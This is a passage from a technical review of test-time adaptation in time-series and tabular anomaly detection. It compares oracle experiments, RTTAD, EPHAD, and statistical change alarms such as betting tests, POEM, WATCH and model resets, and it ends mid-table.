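Daphnet contains accelerometer recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, and its anomalies are episodes in which a patient's walking briefly freezes. According to *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026), weak or irregular motion usually replaces the regular acceleration of each stride, and the ankle hardly moves once the freeze has set in. If the normal data include moments of standing still, a network that learns to reconstruct them might also learn to reconstruct freezing. Mao and colleagues do not test this explanation. The frozen detector did perform better than chance, because a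 fall of 21.7 points means that its AUPRC was at least 0.217 in that setting, compared with 0.079 for random scores.

### Correlations across and within benchmarks

Over all 180 settings, the rank correlation between the immediate reduction in reconstruction error and the change in AUPRC was 0.605. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.81, so an operator may learn almost nothing about detection from the error reduction.

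The two measures of score changes tracked AUPRC more closely:

| Rank correlation with the change in AUPRC | Selective compression | Net pair gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 180 settings | 0.736 | 0.745 |
| Medians of the nine benchmarks | 0.667 | 0.728 |
| Settings within the same benchmark | 0.144 | 0.106 |

The correlation in the first two rows arises partly because AUPRC and net pair gain both measure how the same scores rank the same labelled readings. They would tend to move together whatever the network did.

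The correlations nearly disappear within benchmarks, so neither measure would have helped much in choosing between optimisers for a given machine, even if an operator had the labels needed to calculate it. In MSL, SMAP and Genesis, all the changes in AUPRC were below one point, so their order within each benchmark may be mostly noise. That would weaken the correlations there even if a real relationship existed elsewhere.

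### The normal readings that the selector had rejected

Absorption may not fully explain the 63 settings in which only the oracle improved. The practical copy trained on any anomaly that scored below the threshold, and the oracle did not. But the oracle also trained on normal readings that the practical copy had rejected for scoring too high, the kind that CANDI was designed to recover.

The oracle may also have taken larger update steps. Mao and colleagues divide the loss by the full window length, so if the errors are similar, a window with three of its 12 readings accepted produces a quarter of the loss of a window with all 12 accepted. With SGD, the step shrinks in proportion, but AdamW largely compensates by rescaling its gradients.

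A threshold on the score cannot tell hard normal readings from anomalies. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Angel or Devil*, describe this problem in training sets that contain unlabelled anomalies. They add a second test, which estimates how far the network's best weights would move if a sample counted slightly more:

$$P(s,\theta)=\left|H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(s,\theta)\right|$$

Here $L$ is the loss on sample $s$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that anomalies contain more rapid fluctuations than hard normal samples, and that the weights respond less to such fluctuations. Their method uses both tests to delete suspected anomalies from the training set and to add more samples like the hard normal ones. It improved four detectors by up to 8%.

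The method works during training, but during use it might sort a pump's readings the wrong way round, because opening a valve changes the pressure abruptly, while wear changes it slowly and adds few rapid fluctuations.

Mao and colleagues came closer to separating absorption from the loss of useful data in a check based on CANDI. The check covers 45 settings, which combine the nine benchmarks with five seeds and one optimiser setting. The autoencoder stays frozen, and only CANDI's added modules are trained. The practical copy updates on the windows that CANDI's selector chooses. Of the two oracles, one updates on every window that contains only normal readings, and the other updates on the selector's windows after removing any that contain a labelled anomaly.

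| Windows used for updates | Settings with a clear gain | Of these, settings where the practical copy had none |
|---|---|---|
| CANDI's selection | 7 | – |
| CANDI's selection without anomalous windows | 8 | 1 |
| All fully normal windows | 25 | 18 |

Deleting the anomalous windows turned one failed setting into a clear gain, while using all the normal windows did so for 18. In this check, the practical copy therefore seems to have failed mostly because it lacked normal data, and absorption made little difference to whether it reached a clear gain.

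This result has several weaknesses. The 18 rescued settings could come from as few as four benchmarks, since each appears five times. Counting clear gains is also a coarse measure, because absorption could lower a detector's AUPRC by ten points without changing the count if the detector still beat the frozen copy by one point. Deleting a window because of a single anomalous reading also removes up to 11 normal ones, which could have hidden some of the benefit of removing the anomaly.

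CANDI's selector may also have picked few anomalies, leaving little to delete. In CANDI's own experiments on server 2-1, only 183 of the 11,258 selected windows were anomalous.

### Putting some anomalies back

To test the effect of labelling errors, Mao and colleagues also changed some anomalous labels to normal, so that the oracle trained on those readings, and still measured detection with the original labels. This is a fairly direct test of absorption, because it added anomalies to the oracle's updates without removing any of the readings already there.

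In one version, the oracle trained on the first and last tenth of each anomaly, or about a fifth of its readings, and none of the 45 settings changed outcome category. In the other, it trained on a tenth of all anomalous readings, mostly whole anomalies, and five settings changed category.

Whole anomalies thus had more effect than edges, even though they added fewer readings. This may be because the edges often look nearly normal. It may also be because the oracle stops learning from an anomaly after its first tenth in the edge version, but updates window after window when given a whole anomaly. That difference would matter more for a long fault, such as a blocked air line, than for a brief glitch. But five settings could all belong to one benchmark, and here too a large loss of AUPRC could leave the category unchanged.

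### Nine benchmarks and their labels

The oracle removed only labelled anomalies, so any fault that the annotators missed went into its updates as normal data. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found unlabelled anomalies and normal data labelled as anomalous in all the benchmarks they examined. In one data set, the labels attribute an anomaly to the New York marathon, but the clock change on the same day caused it. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) lists SMD, PSM, SWaT, SMAP and MSL, five of the nine benchmarks here, among those with wrong labels, trivially easy anomalies or unrealistic shares of anomalies.

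Daphnet, GECCO and Genesis come from a more carefully checked collection that Liu and Paparrizos assembled in *The Elephant in the Room* (2024). Four people inspected the candidate recordings and removed those with visible flaws, using the output of several detectors to help judge the labels. Bad labels are therefore a less likely explanation for Daphnet's poor result than they would be for a poor result on SMAP, though such checks cannot catch every error.

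Liu and Paparrizos also object to measures that judge each reading separately, as AUPRC does. If a detector's score rises slightly late, AUPRC can drop a lot even though an operator would hardly notice the delay. Some of the changes in Mao and colleagues' results could come from shifts in timing.

Moderate changes to the labels did not alter the overall result. Mao and colleagues moved the edges of each anomaly outwards or inwards by a tenth of its length, or relabelled a tenth of the anomalous readings as normal. They changed the labels used for the updates, the evaluation or both, and at most six of the 45 settings changed category. However, they chose the relabelled anomalies at random, whereas human annotators are more likely to miss subtle anomalies, which are also the kind that a selector lets through.

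The small number of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. When Mao and colleagues resampled whole benchmarks instead of treating the 180 settings as independent, the 95% confidence interval was 12% to 60% for the share of settings in which only the oracle improved, and 19% to 81% for the share in which neither copy improved.

The proportions also depend on the type of network. The table gives the percentage of 180 settings in each category for two other reconstruction models: USAD, which has two decoders, and LSTMED, a recurrent network that processes readings in sequence.

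| Network and the part that adapts | Both improve | Only the oracle improves | Neither improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, all of it | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| USAD, all of it | 16% | 29% | 55% |
| USAD, decoders only | 18% | 23% | 58% |
| LSTMED, all of it | 7% | 16% | 78% |
| LSTMED, decoder only | 4% | 14% | 81% |

Under the oracle, freezing the encoder did not make clear gains more common for either network. These models all detect anomalies by reconstruction error, and Mao and colleagues caution that the findings may not carry over to detectors that forecast the next reading or estimate how probable it is.

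The study also does not test the case in which absorption should be worst. None of its copies updated on every reading without a selector, as Saurav and colleagues' 2018 detector did. Anomalies also made up at most 28% of the readings in each benchmark, whereas in most of the flow-rig recordings that Sun and Fink used, a single fault took up more than half the data.

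## Tabular detectors made worse by careless adaptation

*When Normality Shifts*, by Huang, Qiao and colleagues, describes RTTAD, a detector for tables whose rows are separate cases, such as patients or glass samples. Unlike methods that use a selector to keep suspected anomalies out of the updates, RTTAD includes them and is trained to reconstruct them badly. The paper reports that weakened versions of RTTAD detect anomalies worse than the same network with no adaptation, and presents this as evidence that blind adaptation is harmful.

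### A normality shift made by clustering

The experiments use 15 public datasets of 129 to 11,183 rows each. Huang and colleagues created the normality shift themselves by splitting the normal rows into clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups similar rows around shared centres. They divided the largest cluster between the training and test sets, then put all other normal rows and all the anomalies in the test set. The detector is therefore trained on only one kind of normal row, and the other kinds first appear in the test set, alongside the anomalies.

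To measure the shift, the paper uses two statistics from *AnoShift* (2022), a benchmark built on ten years of network traffic. One compares histograms of each column, and the other measures how far apart the two sets of rows lie. The two statistics rank the datasets' shifts differently. Optdigits, a set of handwritten digits, has the smallest shift on the histogram measure and the largest on the distance measure.

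Both the normal traffic and the attacks in *AnoShift* changed naturally over the years. Li and colleagues, who tested ACR on it, note that attackers deliberately make new attacks resemble normal traffic. A shift simulated by clustering instead keeps the anomalies the same and introduces the new normal rows all at once, as separate groups. This imitates a machine switching to a new operating mode fairly well, but it imitates slow ageing poorly.

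Clustering can also make the new normal rows look more abnormal than the anomalies. On pendigits, a dataset of handwritten digits, RTTAD's network had an AUROC of 0.414 before adaptation, which is worse than random.

### Learning some rows and unlearning others

RTTAD's network is an autoencoder that receives each row through several learned masks, which weaken different columns. Its main training task is to reconstruct the full row $x$ from a masked copy. Its auxiliary task is to predict the full row's embedding (the numbers the encoder computes from it) from the masked copy's embedding. The training loss $L_{\text{train}}$ combines the errors on both tasks with a term that keeps the masks different from one another.

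At test time, RTTAD scores all the test rows and fits a mixture of bell curves to the scores to decide which rows it can label confidently. The lowest-scoring rows become pseudo-normal, the highest-scoring rows become pseudo-anomalous, and RTTAD leaves out the rest. For each group of $C$ rows, the update minimises

$$L=\frac{\sigma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\Big[L_{\text{train}}(x_i)+\lVert h_i-n(h_i)\rVert^2\Big]$$

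Here $h_i$ is the row's embedding and $n(h_i)$ is its three nearest neighbours among the embeddings of known normal rows. The sign $\sigma$ is $+1$ for pseudo-normal rows, so the network learns to reconstruct them and pulls their embeddings towards their normal neighbours. For pseudo-anomalous rows $\sigma$ is $-1$, which reverses both effects.

RTTAD then adds the pseudo-normal rows to the known normal rows and repeats the process until too few confident rows remain. It computes its final scores only after this process ends, so it suits a table that someone analyses after the fact but would be too slow for a pump's alarm. To turn scores into yes-or-no labels, RTTAD also needs the contamination fraction, because it flags that share of the rows.

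### What the ablation compares

An ablation removes parts of a method one at a time to find out what each contributes. The first two columns of numbers below are averages over the 15 datasets. Thyroid is a medical dataset.

| Version | AUROC | AUPRC | AUROC, thyroid | AUROC, pendigits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.783 | 0.549 | 0.864 | 0.414 |
| Earlier normal patterns not retained | 0.659 | 0.516 | 0.280 | 0.884 |
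| No neighbour term | 0.643 | 0.509 | 0.419 | 0.751 |
| No auxiliary task | 0.680 | 0.555 | 0.754 | 0.947 |
| Full RTTAD | 0.841 | 0.639 | 0.963 | 0.731 |

Adaptation without retention lowered AUROC below the unadapted network's on 11 of the 15 datasets, and adaptation without the neighbour term did so on 12. AUPRC fell by an average of 0.03 without retention and 0.04 without the neighbour term, much less than AUROC did.

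Huang and colleagues conclude that adaptation "devoid of risk awareness" severely damages a detector, but they do not describe either ablated version of RTTAD as updating on every row. The version without the neighbour term still has the confidence filter and still treats the two groups differently. The version without retention adapts only to the current test rows and does not keep the normal patterns it learned earlier. Its label, "w/o adapt", suggests a different change, so what it leaves out is not entirely clear. Both versions may have learned no more anomalies than the full method did, but they are less firmly anchored to data known to be normal. The ablation therefore shows that poorly anchored adaptation harms detection, but it does not isolate the effect of absorption.

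One could run the full method twice, once with every test row treated as pseudo-normal and once with only the rows labelled normal, as in Mao and colleagues' oracle. Any difference between the runs would come from the anomalies.

Absorption also does not easily explain the lowest scores. On the glass dataset, AUROC fell from 0.697 to 0.083 without the neighbour term. A network that had learned to reconstruct every row equally well would have an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.083 means that most normal rows scored above most anomalies, which could happen if the reversed loss was pushing normal rows away. However, the glass dataset has only nine anomalies, so this figure is not very reliable.

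RTTAD's gain came at test time. The auxiliary task did not make the network a better detector before adaptation. Without adaptation, RTTAD averaged 0.783 in the same comparison, slightly below the 0.799 of MCM, an earlier masked autoencoder that does not adapt.

### Why a reversed loss is hard to control

Suppose a row has a reconstruction error of $r$ and gradient descent can change $r$ directly. With the ordinary loss $r^2$ and learning rate $\eta$, each step multiplies the error by $1-2\eta$. Reversing the sign of the loss changes the factor to $1+2\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, an error of 1 then grows to 6.2 in ten steps. Each step adds more than the last, and the growth continues because $-r^2$ has no minimum.

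Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) had this problem with labelled anomalies in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*. The optimisation diverged when they trained with the negative squared distance from a centre, so they switched to the inverse, $1/r^2$, which ACR also uses. With that loss, the same ten steps raise the error only from 1 to about 1.8.

RTTAD stops when it runs out of confident rows, which may prevent divergence. But it averages the loss within each group, so 50 pseudo-anomalous rows count as much as 5,000 pseudo-normal ones. A normal row mistakenly placed in the smaller group therefore has 100 times the weight of a row in the larger group, before accounting for its larger error. Because the network uses the same parameters for every row, it may also get worse at reconstructing similar normal rows.

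For the pump that moved to 4.4 bar, this would have the opposite effect to absorption, teaching the detector to treat healthy readings as faults. Those readings have residuals six times the threshold, so a confidence filter would probably label them anomalous, and training against them would make the false alarms worse. UniEnt carries a similar risk for classifiers when it raises the entropy of suspected unknowns.

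Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, had already trained detectors against suspected anomalies, although in the original training data. Their method, LOE, labels a fixed share of the rows as anomalous, updates the network and then labels them again. Because these labels can be overconfident, a "soft" version gives each suspect half the normal loss and half the anomaly loss. With the inverse loss, that is

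$$\tfrac12\left(r^2+\frac{1}{r^2}\right)$$

which is smallest at $r=1$, so a doubtful row settles at a middling distance. With RTTAD's reversed loss, the two halves would cancel to zero. Hedging would then amount to leaving the row out, as an ordinary selector does.

*An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (Patra and Ben Taieb, 2025) compared these options on seven image collections with contaminated training data. Average AUROC was 0.789 when the detector ignored the contamination, 0.818 when it removed suspected anomalies, 0.808 when it trained against them as certain anomalies and 0.847 with the soft version. On images of house numbers, training against suspected anomalies as if they were certain reduced AUROC from 0.618 to 0.539. Suspected anomalies can evidently be useful for training, but treating them all as certain lost much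 of the benefit.

### When the rows pushed away are normal

Huang and colleagues checked RTTAD's pseudo-labels against the true labels on four datasets. The table gives the percentage correct in each of the first four rounds.

| Dataset | Anomalies in the whole dataset | Correct pseudo-normal labels | Correct pseudo-anomalous labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendigits | 2% | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 7, 0, 0, 0 |
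| Cardiotocography | 22% | 98, 75, 96, 74 | 59, 52, 24, 67 |
| Cardio | 10% | 100, 100, 100, 91 | 88, 82, 76, 88 |
| Breastw | 35% | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |

On pendigits, 93% of the rows that RTTAD trained against in the first round were normal, and in the next three rounds all of them were. Many of these normal rows probably came from the held-out clusters, which adaptation was supposed to learn. The pseudo-normal labels were all correct, but this is less impressive than it looks because nearly all the rows in this dataset are normal.

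RTTAD still raised AUROC on pendigits from 0.414 to 0.731, so learning the pseudo-normal rows may have helped more than the reversed training hurt. But it flags about as many top-ranked rows as there are anomalies, 156 here, so its F1 of 0.115 means that only about 18 of the flagged rows were real anomalies. The unadapted network found 3. The version without the auxiliary task found 105, far more than full RTTAD, even though full RTTAD had the best average performance across datasets.

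The paper responds that pseudo-label accuracy fluctuates rather than falling steadily, so errors do not compound. Accuracy did fluctuate on cardio and cardiotocography, but on pendigits it fell to zero, so no further decline was possible. Even a constant error rate can do growing damage, because every round changes the same weights. The paper adds that RTTAD still beats most of the other 15 methods on pendigits, which is true on AUROC (11) and F1 (9) but not on AUPRC (7).

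The Cardiotocography dataset is a better place to look for absorption. In the fourth round, 26% of its pseudo-normal rows were anomalies, compared with 22% in the whole dataset, so by then the filter was doing little to exclude anomalies. The full method raised AUPRC on this dataset by less than 0.01. That small gain is consistent with absorption having cancelled some of the benefit, but the experiment has no run with clean labels for comparison.

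Huang and colleagues also tried filtering the pseudo-labels with two small networks that choose training samples for each other. Average AUROC was 0.841 without filtering, and 0.771, 0.820, 0.777 and 0.829 when the filter discarded 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels. AUPRC was highest at 40%, where it was 0.663, compared with 0.639 without filtering. These were single runs, and the uneven rise and fall in AUROC suggests that chance alone may move the results by several points.

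### Adjusting the scores and leaving the weights alone

Patra and Ben Taieb's own method, EPHAD, does not retrain the detector. They designed it for detectors whose training data contained unnoticed anomalies, rather than for normality shifts, but it could be applied to both. It adds outside evidence to the detector's output:

$$s'(x)=s(x)+\frac{T(x)}{\beta}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the negated anomaly score, so a higher value means more normal. $T(x)$ is the evidence that the input is normal, and a smaller $\beta$ gives that evidence more weight.

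For the pump, $T$ could measure how well the pressure fits the manufacturer's curve at the current flow rate. A healthy reading of 4.4 bar at a higher flow rate would then gain points, but a reading from a worn impeller at the old flow rate would not.

If the detector's output is a probability density $f$, EPHAD multiplies it by $e^{T/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z$, the average of $e^{T/\beta}$ under $f$. Patra and Ben Taieb prove that this brings $f$ closer to the true density of normal data only if

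$$\text{average of }\frac{T(x)}{\beta}\text{ over normal data}>\log Z$$

Evidence that varies at random fails this test because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is larger than the average exponent, so irrelevant evidence does harm.

The tabular experiments support this. Their evidence comes from two classical detectors run on the test rows. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of points around a row with the density around its neighbours, and an isolation forest counts how many random splits separate a row from the others. The table gives AUROC with $\beta=0.5$. DeepSVDD and ECOD are two other detectors.

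| Data | Detector | Detector alone | Evidence | Evidence alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | DeepSVDD | 0.645 | LOF | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| Vowels | Isolation forest | 0.660 | LOF | 0.891 | 0.886 |
| Breastw | Isolation forest | 0.995 | LOF | 0.463 | 0.641 |
| Pendigits | Isolation forest | 0.819 | LOF | 0.472 | 0.556 |
| Pendigits | ECOD | 0.906 | LOF | 0.472 | 0.907 |
| Pendigits | LOF | 0.149 | Isolation forest | 0.920 | 0.688 |

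Adaptation greatly improved poor detectors when the evidence was good, but bad evidence made an almost perfect detector much worse. The same LOF evidence hurt the isolation forest on pendigits but left ECOD unchanged, probably because the two detectors score on different scales. A given $\beta$ can therefore give the evidence heavy weight for one detector and almost none for another.

Patra and Ben Taieb propose a method for setting $\beta$ without labels, using the entropies of the detector's and the evidence's predictions. As printed, the method calculates both entropies from ranks alone, so they are equal unless there are ties, and $\beta$ always comes out close to 1. The software presumably does something else, since its results differ from those for $\beta=0.5$ in ways that a larger $\beta$ would not explain.

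The industrial test used simulated thermal images of a solar power plant. Contaminated training data lowered a detector's AUROC from 0.949 to 0.905. Two rules provided additional evidence: consecutive images should be similar, and an image's average temperature should be close to that day's average. The rules alone reached only 0.695, but adding them to the detector brought it back up to 0.935. A fault that lasted all day would also shift the daily average, so the temperature rule might miss it.

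EPHAD never changes the detector's weights, so a wrong adjustment cannot corrupt the detector for later inputs, and an operator can recover the original scores by removing the evidence. But if a fault gets a normal score from both the detector and the evidence, adding the two scores does not help. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, EPHAD had an average AUROC of 0.747, below RTTAD's 0.841, although on pendigits EPHAD led by 0.892 to 0.731.

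In *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) adjust the data instead. Their method, TUNE, works on graphs, such as networks of linked accounts, and aligns the attributes of the shifted data with those of the original data. They tested it on real and synthetic shifts. They also found that unfamiliar normal nodes distort the representations of familiar ones linked to them, a source of false alarms that is absent when rows are separate. Making new data look like old data could also hide a fault, much as subtracting a running mean does.

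EPHAD can still absorb a fault, depending on the evidence it uses. If the evidence comes from LOF, a persistent fault may be rated as normal because its many similar readings form a dense cluster, much as recurring defects lower one another's scores in MuSc. The pump manufacturer's curve would keep indicating the fault however long it lasted, because the curve does not depend on the incoming data.

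## Statistical alarms that watch the adaptation

EPHAD protects a detector by never changing its weights. Other methods let the model adapt while running a separate statistical test that raises an alarm when something seems to have changed. Several of these tests are running bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

### A wager with a limit on false alarms

Before deployment, engineers record the model's scores on a large set of healthy data. During use, each new score gets a rank $u$, the share of recorded scores below it. If nothing has changed, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5.

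The wager starts with a wealth of 1. Before each reading, the test picks a stake $\epsilon$ between −2 and 2 using only past readings. It then multiplies the wealth by

$$1+\epsilon\,(u-0.5)$$

With a stake of 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a rank of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed and past readings don't help predict the next rank, the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake, so no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average.

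Suppose the test stops as soon as the wealth reaches 100. Its expected wealth when it stops is at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. More generally, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/a$ is at most $a$, which is Ville's inequality, from 1939. For $a = 0.01$, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 100.

This guarantee is strong because the wager's 1% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the whole life of the machine. By comparison, a three-sigma rule has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 independent healthy readings.

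If a frozen copy of the pump's autoencoder supplies the scores, every score after the pressure falls to 4.4 bar exceeds all the recorded ones. Each reading then has $u=1$, and a stake of 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.5. Starting from 1, the wealth passes 100, the alarm threshold for $a = 0.01$, at the twelfth reading. With $a = 0.001$, the alarm would take 18 readings. A subtler change that put every rank at 0.6 would take 49 readings to trigger the alarm at $a = 0.01$.

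The frozen copy and the recorded scores never change, so adaptation cannot alter this reference. A lasting fault keeps multiplying the wealth, and even the slow ramp that a moving average misses eventually triggers the alarm. But a harmless change also triggers the alarm, which then stays on until someone checks the pump and records a new reference.

### Adapting until the wager stops winning

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses such a wager both to detect changes and to steer the adaptation. Its method, POEM, monitors the entropy of a classifier's predictions and compares it with entropies recorded on unlabelled data from the original conditions. POEM learns how much to stake from past wins and losses.

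Tent always lowers the entropy, whereas POEM moves it towards the recorded distribution. For an input with rank $u$, the target rank is

$$\tilde u=\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,u^2+\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)u$$

With a stake of 1 and a rank of 0.9, the target rank is 0.855. POEM looks up the recorded entropy at that rank and takes a gradient step towards it. If nothing has changed, the stake stays near 0, so the target nearly equals the current rank and the network's weights hardly change.

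On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, POEM raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 51.7% to 67.4%, while Tent raised it to 62.2%. On an older type of network, POEM raised accuracy from 31.4% to 38.9%, while Tent lowered it to 25.5%.

POEM has a weakness as an alarm because it compares fixed, recorded entropies with new ones from the adapting network, and each update is designed to make the wager less profitable. On slightly brightened images, the wealth reached about $10^{200}$ without adaptation, but with adaptation it grew more slowly and then levelled off. Bar and colleagues interpret the plateau as success, because the network's entropies have become indistinguishable from the original ones.

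That is reasonable for brightened photographs of known objects. But if an unknown fault filled the stream, the same plateau could mean that the network had become as confident about the fault as about its known classes. The wealth would probably have passed 100 before then, so the first alarm would still sound. If an operator dismissed it and restarted the wager, a second alarm might never sound, whereas a wager on the entropies of a frozen copy of the network would keep winning.

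POEM waits for 100 inputs before its first update, which gives its betting test time to detect a change that is present from the start. But if a fault begins later, the network is already adapting when the fault appears.

The wager can also win for harmless reasons. Bar and colleagues warn that a change in how often each class appears may trigger unnecessary adaptation. This could happen if a plant spent more time in one of its normal states.

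### Estimating errors from the model's own confidence

Entropy can change without the classifier becoming less accurate, so *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) tests for increased error instead. Its alarm sounds when the adapting model's average error since deployment exceeds the original model's error by more than a tolerance, usually five percentage points. The test replaces the wager with a confidence sequence, a lower limit on the average error that holds, with a chosen probability, at all time steps at once.

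Nobody labels the incoming data, so the method estimates errors from confidence. It treats a prediction as suspect if the highest class probability is below a threshold. It also keeps 1,000 labelled samples from the original conditions, on which it measures how often a suspect prediction is nevertheless correct. For classification error, the lower limit is then roughly

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{share suspect now}\;-\;\text{share suspect but correct originally}$$

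If 30% of current predictions are suspect, and 5% of the original predictions were suspect but correct, then at least about 25% of current predictions are wrong.

This holds only if the share of suspect but correct predictions exceeds its original level by no more than the share of confident mistakes. Confident mistakes therefore never invalidate the limit, but they make it less informative. If the network is wrong about 30% of its inputs and confident about all of them, the formula gives a limit below zero and the alarm does not go off. Entropy minimisation pushes a network towards this state.

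Schirmer and colleagues partly correct for this by choosing a new threshold after each update, based on how the adapted network performs on the same 1,000 labelled samples. If adaptation has made the network more confident about everything, the threshold rises. But those samples contain no examples of a new fault, so they cannot be used to detect whether the network has become confident about that fault in particular.

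The experiments allowed a total false-alarm probability of 20%, much looser than the 1% in the pump example. With severe noise on ImageNet images, the alarm sounded in fewer than 25 steps for all four adaptation methods. It stayed silent on clean images and on satellite photographs where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. It also detected a deliberately induced collapse, in which a very high learning rate led Tent to assign every image to the same class.

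Confidence worked poorly for methods that adapt only the last layer, and the alarm failed under severe shifts. The distance between an input's features and the nearest class centre was a better signal in these cases. An operator could not easily tell which signal to trust, because checking the assumption requires labels from the stream. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests a model's running error, but uses a small number of true labels.

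Averaging the error since deployment also delays the detection of late faults. Suppose the original error rate is 5%, the limit is 10%, and a fault makes every prediction wrong. After 100 healthy steps, the average passes the limit at the sixth faulty step. After 10,000 healthy steps, it takes 556 faulty steps, and allowing for statistical uncertainty would add more. Restarting the average regularly would shorten the delay, but every restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

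### Two wagers in WATCH

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to identify what kind of change has occurred. They run one wager on a fixed model's prediction errors and another on its inputs alone. Computing the errors requires the true outcomes, which are scarce for most classifiers. But if a model predicts a pump's pressure from its flow, the pressure gauge supplies the true outcome immediately.

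If the pressure falls while the flow stays the same, only the wager on errors wins, and WATCH reports that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If an operator opens the valve, the wager on inputs wins as well, and WATCH starts reweighting its earlier readings. Each reading $x$ gets a weight proportional to $g(x)/f(x)$, where $f$ describes how common such inputs were before and $g$ describes how common they are now.

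Suppose 90% of the earlier readings came from a low flow, with errors near 0.05 bar, and the rest from a high flow, with errors near 0.2 bar. When the pump moves permanently to the high flow, every new error ranks in the top 10%, and an unweighted wager soon wins. After reweighting, WATCH compares the new errors almost entirely with earlier ones at the high flow, so their ranks look ordinary again.

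Reweighting cannot help if the new flow lies outside everything recorded before. WATCH then raises an alarm and attributes it to an extreme change in the inputs. The valve opening from the first section would be an example. WATCH also shares a weakness with TARD's separation of control and sensor variables, because a fault may change the inputs too.

The table shows the average number of data points between a harmful change and the alarm, with the false-alarm probability limited to 1%. The last column gives results for an earlier test that tracks how often the true outcome falls outside the predicted range.

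| Data | WATCH | Wager without weights | Earlier risk test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weights made almost no difference to the delay, but they helped when the inputs changed harmlessly. On the medical data, WATCH avoided the unnecessary alarms that the unweighted wager raised after such a change.

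Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theorem behind the guarantee. The original version omitted the condition that each new data point may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The correction did not affect the experiments, because they assume independent data, which meet the condition. Machine readings usually violate the condition because, for example, a bearing's temperature depends mostly on its temperature a moment earlier.

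### When neighbouring readings are related

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) used frozen models that forecast the next 96 values of a series, such as electricity use, and an adapter that corrects the forecasts using past errors. They ran a standard wager with a 5% false-alarm limit on the adapter's errors. The wager raised an alarm in all 180 runs on data without any injected change, while the limit allows an average of nine.

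WATCH also raised an alarm in all 180 runs, and in 141 of them before its reweighting began. Han and colleagues chose the input features and settings for this test themselves, so other configurations might do better.

One cause is that consecutive 96-step forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values. A single odd value therefore affects 96 errors in a row, and the wager counts each error as new evidence. In simulations where nothing changed, the wager raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had its own noise, and in 58 or 59 when the forecasts shared noise. The frozen models' errors also triggered alarms in all 45 runs, so the guarantee can fail even without adaptation. Detectors that score overlapping windows, as CANDI does, would face the same problem.

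Another experiment measures absorption almost directly. Han and colleagues moved a series to a new level partway through and kept it there. They then looked for alarms within 960 steps, using either the adapter's errors or the frozen model's. They tested only every 96th error to reduce the overlap. Their test was an e-detector, which in effect starts a new bet at every step and adds up the wealth from all the bets, so losses during a long healthy period don't delay a later alarm.

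| Size of the shift | Alarms from the adapter's errors | Alarms from the frozen model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0 of 45 runs | 28 of 45 runs |
| Three times larger | 0 of 45 runs | 45 of 45 runs |

After the larger shift, the adapter's error score rose to between 7 and 42 times its usual level for the first 96 steps on four of the five series, then fell below that level. The frozen model's score stayed at about 130 times its usual level. The adapter had adapted to the change before enough evidence had accumulated for the test.

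The test on the frozen model's errors was also imperfect. It took a median of 405 steps to detect the smaller shift, and on two of the five series it failed to detect that shift within 480 steps in every run. On unchanged data, it raised 0.76 alarms per run, with no valid limit on that rate.

### Going back to the original model

An alarm can also undo the adaptation. In *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) keep an unadapted copy of the network and use it to compute batch-normalisation statistics for each incoming batch. They compare these with a running average of earlier batches. If the difference jumps by more than 15 standard deviations, they reset the adapting network to its original parameters. The threshold is a rule of thumb and gives no guarantee about false alarms.

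Resets helped greatly when one type of image corruption followed another. Tent's average error over 15 corruptions was as follows:

| Data | No resets | Automatic resets | Resets at the true changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.4% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 69.5% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

For a lasting fault, the reset would come too early, when the fault begins and the network has not yet learned anything from it. The restored network would then adapt to the fault for as long as it lasts, and the running average would follow, so no further jump would occur until someone repaired the machine. Going back to the original model would keep the network from learning to treat the fault as normal only if adaptation stayed off until an inspection.

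### From a change to a fault

Switching off adaptation after every alarm can also increase the error. Han and colleagues tested this with the frozen model's errors as the signal and realistic delays before the true values became known. When they corrupted 5% of the data that the adapter learned from, switching temporarily to the frozen model's forecasts after an alarm reduced the error by 30%. When the series had really moved to a new level, the same response doubled the error, and the alarm could not distinguish this case from the first.

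A test can establish that data have changed, but calling the change a fault requires further assumptions, some labels or an inspection. The methods differ in which of these they use:

| Method | What it monitors | Basis for calling a change harmful |
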